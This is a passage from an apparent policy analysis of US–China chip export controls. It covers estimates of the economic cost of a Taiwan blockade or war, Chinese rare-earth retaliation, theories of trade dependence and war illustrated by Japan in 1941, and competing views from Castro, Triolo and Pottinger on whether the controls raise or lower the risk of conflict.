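| Bloomberg Economics, year-long blockade | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% |
| Bloomberg Economics, war between the US and China | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% |
| Industry study, loss of Taiwan's chips | Not given | −16% | −11% |

Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year. Its estimates could be too high, because companies could use stockpiled chips and a blockade would probably end well before a year was up. They could also be too low, because the war estimate leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and a collapse in AI investment could add to the damage. If every industry that depends on chips stopped production, a war would cost the world more than 15 percent of its output.

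Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* estimates that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including $1.6 trillion of company revenue. A phone maker's revenue, for example, includes what it pays for parts, so the total is not comparable with a fall in national output.

In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China loses nearly three times as large a share of its output as the United States does. This weakens the argument that export controls have left China with little to lose. Chinese factories still put Taiwanese chips into phones, computers and cars. Part of the loss comes from the 50 percent tariffs that Bloomberg assumes the two countries would impose on each other. A Chinese government that greatly feared American AI might still accept a loss this large.

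### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

Economic networks tend to develop hubs, a few well-connected firms that carry most of the traffic. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe how governments use them against other countries. A government can collect information from a hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that a guard could watch every inmate. It can also cut a rival off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

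A government can use a network hub on its territory to gather information or to exclude other countries. To do either, it needs legal authority over the firms that run the hub and institutions that can give them orders. In financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could do both. On the internet, the United States could gather information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make companies cut another country off.

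American chip controls have both effects. They stop foreign factories that use American tools from supplying certain Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule also requires suppliers to find out who is using a data centre abroad, which could give Washington more information about Chinese demand.

The political scientist Joseph Nye argued that states with entangled economies are less likely to launch cyberattacks that would also harm themselves. He and Robert Keohane, another political scientist, expected lopsided networks to even out as other hubs developed, but Farrell and Newman think the imbalances last. A hub can last for decades if nobody has a strong reason to bypass it, but a government that uses it as a weapon gives its target that reason.

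Suppose a country could build a substitute for $30 billion, and would lose $10 billion each year its supplier cut it off. If it thinks a cut-off has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, it expects to lose $20 billion over 20 years, so it does not build the substitute. If one cut-off makes it raise its estimate to 30 percent, it expects to lose $60 billion and starts building. A supplier can use cut-offs repeatedly and keep its leverage only where a substitute is extremely expensive or takes a very long time to build, as with ASML's most advanced machines.

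### China's rare-earth controls

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. Many observers saw this as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on countries around the world, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, are used in powerful magnets for electric cars and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

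In October 2025, China extended its export controls to five more rare earths and claimed the right to control products made abroad with Chinese material, as the United States had long done with chips. The United States planned an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and in November China suspended the October measures for a year and the United States shelved the tariff, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA na disputa* (2026).

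When the one-year pause ended, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It later extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. The April 2025 licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain in force. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20 percent on China.

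China won quick concessions by restricting mineral exports. The United States dropped its restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025 and its tariff threat in November. Both governments backed down before the dispute went beyond a trade war, which is some evidence that mutual dependence can limit a quarrel. But China's ban on mineral exports to military users could still matter in a long war, when the United States would need to replace missiles quickly.

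China may not keep its advantage in rare earths. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* argues that China's leverage weakens the more China uses it. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars with no rare earths in their motors. Exame puts China's share of refining at about 70 percent, lower than the usual figure, which would leave buyers more alternatives. Even so, building mines and refineries elsewhere takes years.

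### When dependence restrains and when it provokes

Liberal scholars have long argued that trade discourages war because both sides would lose the benefits. Realists, who stress competition for power, reply that a state that depends on foreign supplies is vulnerable and may fight to secure them. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014), Dale Copeland argued that dependence on trade discourages war when leaders expect trade to continue and makes war more likely when they expect to be cut off.

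Let p be the chance that trade continues, B the benefit it brings, and C the harm from losing it after coming to rely on it. The value of staying at peace is then

pB − (1 − p)C.

Suppose B is 10 and C is 30 for a heavily dependent state, and B is 2 and C is 6 for a slightly dependent one.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace if heavily dependent | Value of peace if slightly dependent |
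|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | −10 | −2 |

If war is worth −5 to each state, neither fights when the chance that trade will continue is 90 percent. At 50 percent, the heavily dependent state fights and the other does not. Heavy dependence therefore gives a state more reason to keep the peace while it trusts its supplier, but more reason to attack once it doesn't. The turning point in this example is 62.5 percent. The calculation assumes that war could secure the supplies or weaken the state that withheld them.

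The best-known example is Japan in 1941. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought roughly 80 percent of its oil from the United States. Washington began restricting exports in 1940, starting with goods such as aviation fuel and scrap metal. In July 1941, after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. American officials then refused to release the money Japan needed to buy oil, which turned the freeze into an embargo. Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies also stopped supplies.

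Japan had enough oil in storage for perhaps two years, and its navy drew on that supply every day. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies instead, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. Many of them doubted that Japan could win a long war, but they expected it to be weaker if they waited.

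This fits Copeland's theory, but the embargo was also a response to conquests Japan had already begun. Without the embargo, Japan might have attacked later, or attacked only European colonies. The case is better evidence that an embargo can widen a war than that it can start a war between countries at peace.

### Chips compared with oil

AI chips resemble oil in 1941 in that a few countries control the supply, the buyer would need years to replace it, and Washington has tightened its restrictions in steps. China also has a limited stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, as Japan had of oil, and Epoch AI expects China's to run out in 2026.

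But a ship burns its fuel, while a data centre can use the same chips for years. Under a complete embargo, China would keep the compute it has and fall behind only as American compute grew. If American compute grew 2.5-fold a year and China's did not grow at all, a fivefold American lead would become about 31-fold in two years. The widening gap would alarm a government that expected compute to decide the balance of power, whereas a lack of oil would have stopped Japan's ships whatever its leaders believed.

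Japan could hope to pump oil from captured wells, whereas China could get little from a captured TSMC factory. China makes some of its own chips, but Japan produced very little oil. China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, an option short of war that Japan did not have. Both China and the United States have nuclear weapons.

All this makes a war to obtain chips much less likely than a war to obtain oil was in 1941, but it does less to lower the risk of an attack meant only to deny chips to the United States.

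### Whether the controls make conflict more likely

Some critics think the controls are creating the competitor that Washington wanted to hold back. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, gives Huawei as an example. Five years ago Nvidia dominated China's AI chip market, and Chinese developers wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Uncertainty about American supplies then pushed customers towards Huawei, whose executives acknowledge that American policy helped the company. Chinese agencies have sometimes opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased its rules. In Copeland's terms, China no longer trusts the trade to continue.

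Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute with some corporate funding. He concedes that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology. Supporters of the controls can add that Huawei has replaced Nvidia in China but its output is far lower. The harm to American firms also looks modest so far. According to ICLE, the first two years of controls were very good for makers of chipmaking equipment, which had warned of a "death spiral".

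Paul Triolo is more worried about war. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he argues that the controls feed a belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. He expects that as companies get closer to AGI, neither Washington nor Beijing will know how far ahead the other is, and either might consider attacking data centres. He also thinks Beijing might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. He blames the controls for China's mineral restrictions and for blocking international work on AI safety. He puts the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown.

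The mineral ban of December 2024 supports Triolo's claim about retaliation. His claim about safety now looks too strong, because in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel while the controls were still in place. However, a channel is far less than the international rules he wants. He also wrote that China's leading AI companies had little or no connection to its military, but purchasing documents show that the PLA has sought DeepSeek's models, even if DeepSeek built them for civilians.

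In the 2023 chapter *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger sees China's dependence on imported chips as a way to prevent war. He urges the United States and its allies to withhold the tools and parts that China needs to build its own chip industry, so that it has to keep importing chips. He compares this to letting China buy oil while stopping it from becoming OPEC. Pottinger argues that Xi would attack Taiwan only if he were optimistic about the consequences, and that the prospect of losing imported chips might make him less so.

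Pottinger's best evidence is that China's ambitions came before the controls. In 2014 the Chinese government set a goal of meeting 70 percent of its chip demand with domestic production by 2025. In 2020 Xi called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China, so that it could deter others from cutting it off. China has also restricted trade with countries including Australia, Norway and South Korea to pressure their governments. Pottinger would answer Castro that China was always going to replace American chips, and that selling it better tools would only help it do so sooner. He found that Chinese toolmakers still bought many parts from American, European and Japanese firms, which gave the allies something to withhold.

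Pottinger accepts that controls usually delay a rival rather than stop it and could be expensive for allied companies. He also thinks chips are unlikely to be a main factor in a decision to invade Taiwan. Even if he is right that the controls did not start China's efforts, they could still have accelerated them, as Castro and CSIS argue.

Pottinger's deterrent works only if China has a supply of chips to lose. In 2023 he wanted to keep chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems without stopping the general flow of chips to China. By late 2026 Nvidia had lost the Chinese market, and Pottinger had opposed selling China the H200. The threat of losing AI chips in a war can't do much to restrain China, which can hardly buy them now. The threat of losing the ordinary chips it gets from Taiwan still has some force.

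Washington could strengthen the deterrent by promising to keep selling China certain chips as long as China did not attack Taiwan, but Beijing might not believe the promise because American policy has changed so many times.
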